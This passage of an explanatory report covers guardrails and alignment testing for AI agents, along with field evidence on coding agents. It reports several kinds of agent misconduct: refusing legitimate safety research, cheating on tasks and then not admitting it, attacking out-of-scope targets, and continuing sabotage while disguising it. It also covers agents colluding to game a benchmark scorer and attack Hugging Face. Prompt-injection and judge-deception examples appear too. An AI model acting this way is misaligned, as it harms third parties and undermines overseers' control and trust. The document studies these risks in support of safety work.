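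Ray also shows that a very expressive rule language makes mistakes hard to find. Before using a rule, an engineer might want a program to check whether the rule can ever block anything. No program can do this for every rule if the language allows two counters that can go up and down and be tested for zero. Such a program exists if counters can only go up and the language is restricted in some other ways. This simpler language can still express identity checks and spending limits, so the airline would lose little by using it.

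### The cost of false alarms

A judge that wrongly flags 2% of harmless actions looks accurate. But if it checks 30 steps, errs independently at each one and stops the run at every alarm, it wrongly stops

$$1 - (1 - 0.02)^{30} \approx 45\%$$

of harmless runs. To keep this below 5%, the false-alarm rate per step would have to be about 0.17%. Adding judges makes the problem worse if any of them can stop the run. With three independent judges at 2% each, about 84% of harmless runs would stop.

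If alarms go to staff instead of stopping the run, staff have to check each one. Suppose one action in 1,000 is a real violation, and the judge catches 95% of violations but also flags 2% of harmless actions. Only about one alarm in 22 is then real. The airline can reduce false alarms by using the judge only before irreversible actions. If the judge checks only one refund per run, it wrongly stops 2% of harmless runs instead of 45%.

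A stricter threshold makes a judge miss fewer violations but raise more false alarms. Ray tested 23 models as judges on 132 short instructions, 35 of them malicious, and set each threshold with a statistical method that limits the share of violations missed. With a limit of 5%, every judge had to block everything. Even a perfect judge would have had to do so, because each calibration set contained only about 17 violations and the standard form of the method needs at least 19 for a 5% limit. With a limit of 10%, Gemma-2-9B wrongly blocked 78% of harmless instructions. More examples might allow a less strict threshold.

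Ray also ran a small agent 949 times with each of two judges and without a judge, on tasks that included attacks. The stricter judge blocked 78% of tool calls. It cut successful attacks from 4.7% to 0.4% of runs, but task success fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. The lighter judge blocked 12% of calls and left task success almost unchanged at 24.3%, but attacks still succeeded in 3.2% of runs.

In another comparison of 389 paired runs, the stricter judge prevented 34 attacks that succeeded without it, but 5 attacks succeeded only when it was present. A blocked agent tries something else, and the new attempt can be worse. So the airline can't predict a guardrail's effect by scoring it on recorded runs, because those runs don't show how the agent reacts to being blocked.

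### How many requirements can become rules

Code can enforce a requirement only if someone has written it down precisely, so whether explicit rules are enough depends on how many of a company's requirements they can express. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 benchmarks for agent safety and security and found that 61% stated no requirements. Another 24% gave only goals such as refusing anything "unsafe", without defining the word.

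They then examined three policies in detail, those of τ²-bench, CAR-bench (an assistant in a car) and MedAgentBench (medical records):

| Policy | Requirements | Enforceable by rules |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | 51 | 42 (82%) |
| CAR-bench | 18 | 17 (94%) |
| MedAgentBench | 57 | 34 (60%) |
| Total | 126 | 93 (74%) |

Of the 93 enforceable requirements, 88 needed only simple checks, such as confirming that a ticket belongs to the customer before cancelling it. None of these policies comes from a company, and language models wrote the medical one because the original benchmark had no medical policy. The 74% is therefore a rough guide to what a real airline or hospital would find. The researchers also left ten of the 34 enforceable medical requirements out of their experiment because they lacked expert knowledge, such as which dosage units suit each drug.

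Enforcing the rules didn't make the agents less useful:

| Benchmark and model | Violations with rules only in the prompt | Success without guardrails | Success with guardrails |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench airline, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| τ²-bench airline, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| CAR-bench, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| MedAgentBench, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

The gains on CAR-bench and MedAgentBench are statistically significant, but those on τ²-bench, which has only 50 airline tasks, could be due to chance. The number of violations with the guardrails on is always zero, because the same code that defines a violation also blocks it.

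Hong and colleagues suggest that the error messages explain the gains. When a rule blocks an action, the message identifies the requirement the agent broke, so the agent can try a permitted alternative. This may also be why explicit rules did much better than DynaGuard in the tests by Kamath and colleagues, where adding DynaGuard as a judge cut the share of retail tasks Qwen3-32B completed from 25.5% to 9.6%. Feedback from a judge that often objects to harmless actions steers the agent away from correct solutions.

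### Harm that rules can't express

The main objection to explicit rules is that they miss any harm nobody managed to write down. An agent could verify a customer's identity, make no forbidden call and still wrongly tell the customer that the fare isn't refundable. Hong and colleagues cite a case in which Air Canada had to pay a customer whom its chatbot had misled. The requirements they couldn't turn into rules include not inventing facts, keeping a suitable tone and anything that depends on common sense.

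Kamath and colleagues report zero harm for Agent-C, but that result doesn't resolve this objection. They tested each domain with 17 tasks in which a customer asks for something forbidden, and counted a run as harmful only if it also broke the policy. An agent that never breaks the policy therefore scores zero harm by definition, even if it does damage that the policy doesn't mention.

Defenders of rules reply that a model judge gives no guarantee even for clear requirements. DynaGuard was given the retail policy and still let an agent disclose order details before identifying the customer. Judges are also easy to mislead. When Ray added a short claim of administrator approval to malicious instructions, the miss rates of 8 of 11 judges rose by 20 to 60 percentage points.

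Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different requirements. If the harm can only happen through a tool call and the airline's records contain the relevant facts, a rule is better than a judge because it catches every violation of the requirement as written. If the harm comes from the wording of a message, a judge that catches most cases is better than no check, as long as its false alarms are tolerable.

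Companies can also redesign a task so that a fixed rule can cover it. To prevent false refund confirmations, the airline could send a fixed message with the amount from its database instead of letting the agent write one. In other cases, rewriting a policy as a fixed rule can lose part of its meaning. τ²-bench forbids the agent from offering compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. A program could block the compensation tool until the customer types "compensation", but the tool would then stay blocked for someone who writes "please pay me for the delay".

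Even a perfectly enforced rule may not prevent the harm it is meant to prevent. A few impostors will still pass the identity check, and the airline can then refund them without breaking the rule. If the airline also gives its agent a tool for issuing travel vouchers, an impostor who can't get a refund may ask for a voucher, which the refund rule doesn't cover.

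## Tests of whether agents stay within their limits

A rule that blocks refunds doesn't cover travel vouchers, so the airline also needs to know what its agent does when no guardrail stops it. Behavioural tests give an agent an opportunity to overstep and record what it does. In this section, an agent is "aligned" if it tries to do what its principal (the person or organisation it works for) asked, within the authority the principal gave it, even when it could take a shortcut or encounters hostile text meant to divert it. Testers can check this from the agent's behaviour alone, without settling whether the model has values of its own.

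An agent can also fail by doing too little. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI lab. They found no confirmed cases of sabotage, but two of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Opus 4.5, frequently refused to help with the research. A refusal harms nobody directly, but the principal doesn't get the legitimate work they asked for. In later tests of Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview, AISI found almost no refusals.

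### Harmful requests

In the simplest kind of test, the user asks the agent to do something harmful. AgentHarm, a 2024 benchmark, gives agents malicious tasks that take several tool calls, in areas such as fraud and harassment. It records how often an agent refuses and how much of the task it completes. Completion matters because an agent that agrees to help but calls the wrong tools does less harm than one that finishes the job. Testers also need to include similar but harmless requests, since otherwise an agent that refuses everything would get a perfect score.

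Newer tests use attackers that adapt. In tests for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), automated attackers held conversations with the model and adjusted their approach after each answer. As with pass^k, the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any attempt. OpenAI reports that Astra resisted these attackers better than earlier models did, even though the attackers differed considerably from those used in Astra's training. The tests excluded the filters that protect the public product, so they measure only the model.

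### Hostile instructions hidden in data

An agent with an honest user can still read text that someone else wrote. A customer might forward a hotel receipt to the airline's agent without noticing a line that tells the agent to send the refund to a different account. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. The benchmark AgentDojo tests for it with three measures:

- usefulness without attack, the share of tasks an agent completes when the data are clean;
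- usefulness under attack, the share it completes without harmful side effects when the data contain hostile instructions;
- attack success, the share of attacked runs in which it does what the hostile text asks.

Suppose one agent completes 85% of its tasks when there is no attack and 60% when there is one, and attacks succeed in 10% of attacked runs. In the remaining 30% of attacked runs, it neither obeys the attacker nor finishes the customer's task, so the attack still disrupts its work. Another agent never opens attachments. It completes 50% of its tasks with or without an attack, and no attacks succeed. Its attack success rate is better, but it can't help customers who have to send a receipt. An attack success rate should therefore always be reported with both measures of usefulness.

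Current models still follow some hostile instructions. The security company Gray Swan tested Astra on 1,810 selected attacks on agents that write code, call tools or operate a computer. According to OpenAI, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeded was 8.5% for Astra, compared with 27.0% for its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol. The average success rate of a single attempt on Astra could be from about 0.6%, if all attacks are equally effective and attempts are independent, to 8.5%, if a few attacks always work and the rest never do. The airline could find and block a few attacks that always work, but limiting repeated attempts would help more against many attacks that each work occasionally.

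On OpenAI's internal test, Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks, up from 96.23%. These figures are averages over single queries, so they can't be compared with Gray Swan's. OpenAI also used automated attacks of the same general kind in training, so Gray Swan's external result is better evidence of how Astra handles unfamiliar attackers.

### Legitimate tasks with a forbidden shortcut

In the third kind of test, the request is legitimate and the data are clean, but an action outside the agent's authority would make the task easier. Taking such a shortcut resembles reward hacking, except that it may affect people and systems outside the test. In its cybersecurity evaluations, AISI counts any out-of-scope or explicitly prohibited action taken to reach the goal as cheating. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model AISI tested attempted to cheat at least some of the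 time, including GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. When models were questioned afterwards, their answers often did not acknowledge it.

In July 2026, such behaviour reached real targets while AISI was running seven models on difficult challenges in simulated computer networks. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, took 17 of them in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but a human maintainer rejected it. AISI found no resulting harm.

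The conditions were unusually permissive. AISI had given the agents live internet access so that they could download tools, and it had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which are filters against dangerous use. According to OpenAI, the instructions identified the networks the agents could attack and named several systems as out of scope, but didn't explain how the agents could use the internet. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that no solution existed within the permitted scope. The faulty prompt can't fully explain the behaviour, because AISI saw similar behaviour in runs where the agent had everything it needed.

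AISI then simulated this kind of situation, using language models to produce every tool response and giving the agents no access to real systems. In September, The Next Web reported the results in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*. A pre-release version of Astra attacked out-of-scope targets in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's cyber classifiers were off in this test too.

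The wording of the instructions had a large effect. In results OpenAI published earlier that month, Astra attacked out-of-scope targets in 60 of 499 simulated runs (12.0%) when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they explicitly ruled it out. An airline therefore has reason to write down even the limits that any employee would take for granted. But Astra didn't always respect a limit it had considered. In a subset of runs chosen because they were more likely to lead to violations, it considered the scope in its reasoning every time. It often asked the user for permission, but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages.

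OpenAI's own tests rank the two models the other way round:

| Behaviour tested | Tester | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retries or evades an action that a safety monitor has denied | OpenAI | 5% | 0% |
| Works around a warning or access barrier | OpenAI | 64% | 19% |
| Attacks a planted out-of-scope service during a very hard cyber task | OpenAI | 55.4% | 0% |
| Causes a misaligned outcome in office tasks | OpenAI | 18.8% | 3.4% |
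| Same office tasks, with written rules on when to ask for approval | OpenAI | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Attacks out-of-scope targets in a simulation | AISI | 6.3% | 29.2% |

The reversal has several possible explanations. OpenAI penalised cheating and unauthorised actions in training, and Astra may have learned to leave nearby test equipment alone without learning to stay within scope in general. Astra is also better at cyber tasks, so it may complete attacks that Sol would start but not finish. Or Astra may have detected that AISI's targets were simulated. Counting attempted and completed attacks separately would help to distinguish greater skill from a greater tendency to overstep.

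The office tasks are closest to the airline's situation. They used realistic email, browsing and sales applications, and their instructions were ambiguous, but there was always a safe way to finish. Without the written approval rules, Sol made unauthorised transactions in 38.0% of the relevant tests and Astra in 6.8%. The rules reduced these rates to 7.4% and 4.3%. Astra's rate of leaking data barely changed, at 4.3% without the rules and 4.5% with them.

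AISI has also tested what models do when placed in a run where sabotage of safety research has already begun. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4% and Opus 4.6 in 3%, while Opus 4.7 never did. Mythos Preview often disguised what it was doing, reasoning about sabotage in private while producing harmless-looking work for the user. A test that starts from a clean history would miss this kind of failure.

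### What a clean record proves

As noted earlier, 100 clean runs rule out only violation rates above about 3%. The general formula assumes that runs are independent and that the agent violates the rule with the same probability $p$ in each. The upper 95% bound is the value of $p$ at which $n$ clean runs would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

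If an agent commits no violations in 300 independent runs, the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on its violation rate is 0.99%. An agent with a true violation rate of 0.5% would still complete all 300 runs without a violation about 22% of the time.

Severe violations can be much rarer than this. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' past coding tasks, had each model produce a new final turn, and used an automated monitor to rate the result. The monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting stored data without asking, in 73 of Sol's runs (0.135%) and 34 of Astra's (0.063%). An agent flagged at Astra's rate would finish a 300-run test with no flags about 83% of the time.

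The bound also assumes that the runs are independent. If the 300 runs are 30 tasks repeated ten times, and the agent always behaves the same way on a given task, the test contains only 30 independent observations and the bound rises to 9.5%. In AISI's live runs, one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. Those runs were therefore not independent, so 10 in 122 can't be treated as a violation rate with an ordinary margin of error.

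Repeating a test many times doesn't show how an agent behaves in situations the test leaves out. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, gave Astra a simulated research task on the welfare of AI models. When the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would do, Astra falsified no labels in 20,000 runs, which gives an upper bound of about 0.015% for that version of the task. Without the explanation, it falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), more than ten times that bound. For the same reason, OpenAI warns that Astra's clean record with the planted service covers only two such services in unusually hard challenges.

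### When the agent recognises a test

Statistical bounds assume that the agent behaves in the test as it would in use. Evaluation awareness is the biggest threat to this assumption because a larger sample doesn't reduce the problem. AISI describes evaluation awareness as models recognising that they are being evaluated and changing their behaviour as a result. The recognition and the change need separate evidence, since a model could notice a test and still act as it normally would.

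Testers usually measure whether an agent recognises a test by having another model search its written reasoning for remarks about being tested. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in 2025 that the rate of such remarks rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run. Apollo has found higher rates in newer models. At the same level of reasoning effort, the remarks appeared in 27.7% of GPT-5.5's runs and 41.1% of Astra's. At the highest level, they appeared in 50.6% of Astra's runs. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

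The effect on a clean record can be severe. Suppose an agent always behaves well in the share $q$ of runs where it recognises the test, and violates the rule with probability $v$ in the rest. If the two groups of runs are otherwise alike, the measured rate is

$$r = (1-q)\,v.$$

With $q = 0.5$, the rate in ordinary use would be twice the measured rate, and 300 clean runs would provide only as much evidence as 150, which raises the upper bound from 1% to 2%. With $q = 0.99$, only three of the 300 runs would be informative.

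The true value of $q$ is unknown because a model may recognise a test without writing it down. In experiments where models were given hints, their written reasoning often left out the hint that had changed their answers. The problem may be growing, since OpenAI found that Astra can control its written reasoning better than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI excluded every case in its replayed coding tasks where either model's reasoning mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This makes stated awareness of the test an unlikely explanation for the improvement, but it doesn't rule out unstated awareness.

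Another method measures how realistic the test is. OpenAI had GPT-5.6 Sol compare replayed runs with the originals and pick the real one. It chose Astra's replayed run 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The replays were fairly hard for Sol to distinguish from the originals, although Astra might detect clues that Sol missed. AISI has built a scaffold that imitates real deployments more closely. The most direct test would run the same scenario in two versions that differ only in how artificial they look. If violations were rarer in the more artificial version, the likely cause would be that the agent recognized the test.

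Awareness can also make an agent look worse than it is. An agent that correctly concludes that its targets are simulated might attack them and still leave real ones alone. Astra often considered that its targets might be simulated in AISI's test, and sometimes identified inaccuracies in the simulation, so the 12.0% and 29.2% rates may overstate what it would do on the real internet. But an agent that mistakes real targets for simulated ones could still attack them. In earlier security incidents, models from other companies stated that real parts of their surroundings were simulated, then took out-of-scope actions.

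### Gated scores

The minimum thresholds described earlier stop a good average from hiding a critical failure. Gated scoring applies the same principle to single actions, so that nothing can offset certain failures. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) uses it to evaluate AI systems that advise the operators of industrial plants. In one of its examples, a model correctly identifies a loss of cooling in a chemical reactor, but the action it recommends is unacceptable because it exceeds the model's authority.

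ADMITBench evaluates each proposed action $e$ through five gates. They cover whether the record is complete, whether the evidence is valid, whether the system has understood the hazard, whether the action is permitted, and whether its physical consequences are acceptable. The score is

$$A(e) = \begin{cases} \text{none}, & \text{if any gate fails},\\ 0.15 s_1 + 0.15 s_2 + 0.20 s_3 + 0.30 s_4 + 0.20 s_5, & \text{otherwise}. \end{cases}$$

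Each $s$ lies between 0 and 1. The first four scores measure quality on the last four gates, and $s_5$ measures how useful the action is compared with other acceptable ones. A forbidden action with $s_3 = 0$ and full marks elsewhere would score 0.80 if the gates didn't exclude it from scoring. In the airline case, a refund without an identity check would drop out of the ranking even if the right customer received the right amount.

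Runs that fail a gate get no score, so an average of the remaining scores can hide failures. An agent that skips the identity check in half of its runs and works perfectly in the other half would average 1.00 over its scored runs. Evaluators therefore have to report the share of runs that pass every gate before the average, and Misra and colleagues recommend also reporting the number of failures at each gate. They treat holding, verifying and escalating as proper actions, so an agent doesn't fail for declining to act when its evidence is poor or its authority too narrow.

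ADMITBench's checks always give the same verdict on the same input, but those verdicts are only as good as the engineering judgments people wrote into the checks. The first release covers only a reactor and a distillation column, both designed within the same project. Wrong rejections also add up across the five gates, as false alarms do when several judges can each stop a run.

### How test results enter release decisions

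Developers publish many of these results in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. OpenAI ran most of Astra's alignment tests itself, and Gray Swan, AISI and Apollo ran others. Outside testers depend on the access a developer gives them. Apollo had three days with a near-final version of Astra and could read its reasoning on only two of those days. It couldn't read Sol's reasoning, so it had to compare Astra's evaluation awareness with that of the older GPT-5.5.

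The tests affected Astra's release. In August, OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security controls. It also made alignment tests a condition for internal use, which applied to a whole model rather than a single action. It released Astra on September 3 even though the model's written reasoning had become harder to monitor and AISI had already recorded the out-of-scope attacks in simulation. OpenAI justified the release with tests in which Astra respected restrictions more often than Sol, and it added automated monitoring for misconduct wherever outside users' agents call tools.

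Comparison with an earlier model is a weak standard for release because it shows whether a developer is making progress, not whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Even a 53% drop in serious flags per task would leave almost as many flags in total if the new model handled twice as many tasks. The comparison also depends on which tests are used, as AISI's results for the same two models show. Six days after the release, OpenAI revised the alignment section of the card to stress that finding no failures does not establish reliability in every setting.

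OpenAI had planned to make GPT-6.1 Astra public in October but shelved it after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in the company's own tests, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026).

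## Evidence from agents in use

Besides testing agents, researchers can observe them doing real work. Researchers cannot control who uses the agents or for what, but they can see whether the work gets finished and what goes wrong. Most of this evidence comes from software development, where programmers adopted agents early and use tools that keep detailed records.

### A company that tried to double its output

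In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers the goal of using AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by the number of merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues can review before someone merges it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at the company from January 2024 to April 2026. The average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times the baseline.

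Some of this rise could have happened without AI. The researchers therefore compared the change in each developer's output after they began using AI tools with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Suppose one developer goes from 20 pull requests to 26 after adopting an agent, while the colleagues go from 20 to 22. The developer's output grew by a factor of 1.30 and the colleagues' by 1.10, so the estimated effect is $1.30/1.10 \approx 1.18$, or an 18% increase.

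With this method, He and colleagues arrive at a main estimate of 1.46 times the earlier output. Only about 12% is a jump when a developer starts using AI. The rest comes from a link between output and accumulated AI use, which the researchers treat as an association because developers who produce more also accumulate more AI-written code. Two methods that compare adopters only with developers who had not yet adopted AI give average effects of 14% and 18%, neither of which is significant at the 5% level. The researchers argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with use. The effect is fairly clearly positive, but its size is uncertain.

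The gain also depended on the age of the code repository. Adoption raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the 12% gain could be due to chance. A high score on a benchmark such as SWE-bench, whose tasks come from established projects, therefore doesn't guarantee a large gain in a company's older code.

The quality of the work is harder to judge. The share of pull requests that developers merged slipped from 91% to 85%, and the share that undid earlier changes fell slightly. He and colleagues see no sign of a sudden drop in quality. But human review also declined, because the number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half:

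| Share of pull requests with | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A review with a comment written by a person | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

People don't undo a change because of a defect they haven't noticed, so a steady rate of reversals is weak evidence of quality when people are checking less. As output grew, spending on Claude Code, the company's main agent, also rose, from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, or about $19 per pull request.

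### From written code to released software

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and examined later stages of the process that turns code into finished software. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active at the same time a year earlier. This avoids using a comparison group from the same year, which could have included people who used AI privately. However, anything else that changed between the two years can affect the result.

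The table shows the increase in each kind of output 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. A commit is a saved set of related changes, and a release is a version of the software published for others to use.

| Tool | Lines of code | Commits | Projects worked on | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | 228.2% | 35.9% | 13.6% | 10.2% |
| Agents that a developer supervises as they work | 741.3% | 109.1% | 25.5% | 20.3% |
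| Agents that work alone on an assigned task | 658.3% | 33.6% | 13.8% | Not measured |
| Sum | 1,627.8% | 178.6% | 52.9% | 30.5% |

The paper's headline figures of 180% more commits and 30% more releases are these sums. They combine estimates from different groups of developers, and the autocomplete group dates from 2022. The release figure also leaves out agents that work alone. Without those agents, commits would increase by 145%, still much more than releases. However, the release estimates cover only developers who had published releases before adoption, a small minority of the sample.

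The percentages also give every developer equal weight. If one developer goes from 1 commit to 2 and another from 100 to 110, their average increase is 55%, but their combined commits rise by only 11%. Supervised agents raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active.

Demirer and colleagues repeated the analysis for tools without AI to check whether people adopt new tools at busy times. Commits rose by a lasting 23% after people adopted Docker, which packages software so that it runs on different machines. Even if busy periods explain that whole rise, it's much smaller than the 109% rise for supervised agents.

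The researchers explain the small rise in releases by bottlenecks. More code helps only if people can review it, combine it and prepare it for release. In their model, if AI multiplies the output of one stage by $A$ while human effort at the next stage stays the same, the output of the next stage grows by a factor of

$$\left[\theta A^{-3} + (1-\theta)\right]^{-1/3}.$$

Here $\theta$ measures how strongly the next stage depends on the earlier one, and the exponents come from the researchers' estimate of how poorly extra code substitutes for human effort. With $\theta = 0.5$, doubling the code raises the next stage's output by 21%, and unlimited code raises it by only 26%.

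The researchers chose this estimate to fit the pattern the model explains, so the good fit doesn't prove the explanation. Some of the extra code may also be padding, since coding agents tend to write more verbose code than people. Data from four app marketplaces suggest that demand may limit the benefit too. The number of new apps rose, but people's total use of apps in the first three months after release did not.

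A benchmark that grades code with unit tests measures a stage of software development where output has grown a lot, but not the later decisions about whether a change is worth having and ready for users. Scores can therefore rise much faster than the amount of useful software, even if every score is valid.

### A randomised trial and the cause of the gains

Neither field study assigned AI tools at random, so eager or unusually busy developers could have skewed the results of both. Becker and colleagues avoided this problem in a 2025 trial by randomly deciding whether developers could use AI on each of 246 real tasks. The 16 participants, all experienced open-source developers, took 19% longer when allowed to use AI. They believed it had made them about 20% faster, which is a good reason to distrust self-reported time savings.

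He and colleagues note that the slowdown fits their own finding of little gain in older code. Earlier randomised trials, mostly of simpler coding tools, had found that people worked 21% to 56% faster on isolated tasks. The 2025 trial was small and used tools from early that year, so it is weak evidence about current agents.

The two field studies also differ on why the gains grew over time. Demirer et al. attribute most of the growth to better models. Among early users of Claude Code, the effect was fairly stable until the release of Claude Opus 4.5 and then rose sharply. Early users of autocomplete, whose model stayed the same, showed no such rise. He et al. link the growth to accumulated use, but warn that their data can't separate the effect of practice from that of better models. When they added a fictitious model release dated August 2025 to their analysis, its estimated effect was as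 large as those of the real releases.

The answer affects what a company can expect from a new model with higher benchmark scores. If better models cause most of the growth, output should rise soon after the company switches, but if practice causes it, the company may have to wait months. Giving a new model to randomly chosen teams on different dates would help settle the question.

### How closely people check agents' work

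Most companies that use agents still rely on people to judge the results. In the survey for *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), 74% of respondents used human checking, 52% used a language model as judge and 42% used fixed rules. Many combined these methods. In one case, an agent recommended actions to keep computer systems running, and engineers carried them out. Other teams had a model rate its confidence in each answer, sent doubtful cases to experts and spot-checked the rest. That arrangement works only as well as the confidence ratings, and in the reliability tests described earlier, such ratings were poor at separating successes from failures.

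A survey of agents in production misses the projects that companies abandoned earlier, so it may make agents look more successful than they are. It could also overstate how much supervision agents generally need, if teams that supervise closely are more willing to discuss their methods.

Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) reports a survey of 1,260 social scientists from February and March 2026. In the survey, 81% had tried chatbots for research, but only 20% had adopted coding agents. Researchers at top universities were 40% more likely to use coding agents, so a simple comparison of users' and non-users' publications would partly reflect differences between universities.

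Records of actual work suggest less checking than the production survey does. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that agents had written for popular open-source projects and found no recorded review for 61% of them. Agents had written most of the comments that did exist. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of merged pull requests made by a person and an AI tool together had no review or comment from anyone else. A maintainer can read a change without leaving a comment, so these figures are upper limits on the share of work that went unchecked.

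*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covered 224 organisations and found that the review rate for AI-assisted pull requests was typically about 8 percentage points lower than for others. The gap disappeared when the analysis was weighted by contributor, so AI may not be the direct cause. A small number of people who submit many changes and rarely get reviews could produce this pattern.

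### Agents attempting open-ended research

Pull requests show how much agents produce, but not whether they can handle a project that requires deciding what to do. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) examined this in two case studies in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use, additional computing credits and open access to the web, but couldn't look up the findings because the papers were unpublished. The researchers who wrote the papers then reviewed the agents' work as they would a conference submission.

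The agents completed all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed directions much like the authors' own, but they tested these on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours, never fundamentally changed course afterwards, and finished with less than half of the model budget spent. This resembles the behaviour of models in the bandit experiments, which stopped exploring too soon, although a research project can go wrong in many other ways.

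The agents had to submit drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made, so lack of feedback wasn't the main problem. The agents' own review process never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds. The agents responded mostly by adding caveats to the text instead of redesigning the experiments.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold and saw nearly all the same failures, so a fault in one model or scaffold is a less likely explanation. But two research questions are too few to estimate a success rate. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. They had spent months on their questions, so the study can't show how a skilled person would have done in six days.

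Other AI-written papers have passed blind peer review, including one of three submitted to a workshop in 2025. These acceptances are hard to interpret when developers can submit many papers and report only those accepted. If each paper had a 10% chance of acceptance, 20 submissions would give an 88% chance of at least one acceptance. As with pass@k, one success among many attempts doesn't show that an agent is reliable.

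The case studies' findings on engineering match the benchmark results. They also support the earlier objection that time horizons reveal little about an agent's judgment when nobody has defined success in advance.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing the agents' decisions. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) contains their findings.

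OpenAI had given the agents tasks from ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. Each agent had to break into a test program through one specified weakness and was told that any other method would count as a failure. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be attacked in the specified way. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack.

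METR concludes that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the benchmark's scorer worked. Within hours, they had found a way to produce the required proof of success without completing the task, so they didn't need the answers. But they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject proof obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI's version of the benchmark had no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the proof they had. Their mistaken expectation helped lead them from trying to cheat on the benchmark to attacking a real company.

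The investigators based this account on more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. They could often trace a message to the agent that wrote it and compare it with that agent's earlier reasoning. Agents wrote that the attack was outside their task but joined because they expected it to help the group. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for others. Tests that run one agent at a time can't reveal such behaviour.

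This evidence has limits. Stated reasoning can omit the real cause of a decision, and about 7% of the transcripts contained actions that agents had falsified, apparently as small trials. The investigators also had so much data that they had to leave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. They found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, and they couldn't rule out deliberate deception.

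It is also partly uncertain why the agents acted as they did. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, and an OpenAI researcher said that agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases. They may have treated requests from other agents as instructions, or they may have been trying to get a passing score. Rerunning the situation with and without such requests would help separate these explanations, but METR had no access to the internal model.

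According to OpenAI, agents had used unauthorised message boards during training since May, and in June a model had gained administrator access to the system that later carried the messages. The agreed scope of the investigation did not include the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, so the report doesn't explain why the July attack was not prevented despite these earlier signs.

### Why incidents don't give a failure rate

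The Hugging Face attack shows that agents can behave this way, but the proportion that did depends on which agents one counts. When the attack began, 533 agents were active on the message board, and more than 90% of them joined in. About 58% of all the agents that used the board during the period took part. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, of which at most about 3.5% took part. These rates wouldn't apply elsewhere, because the agents recruited one another, many had impossible tasks, and OpenAI had switched off filters against dangerous use.

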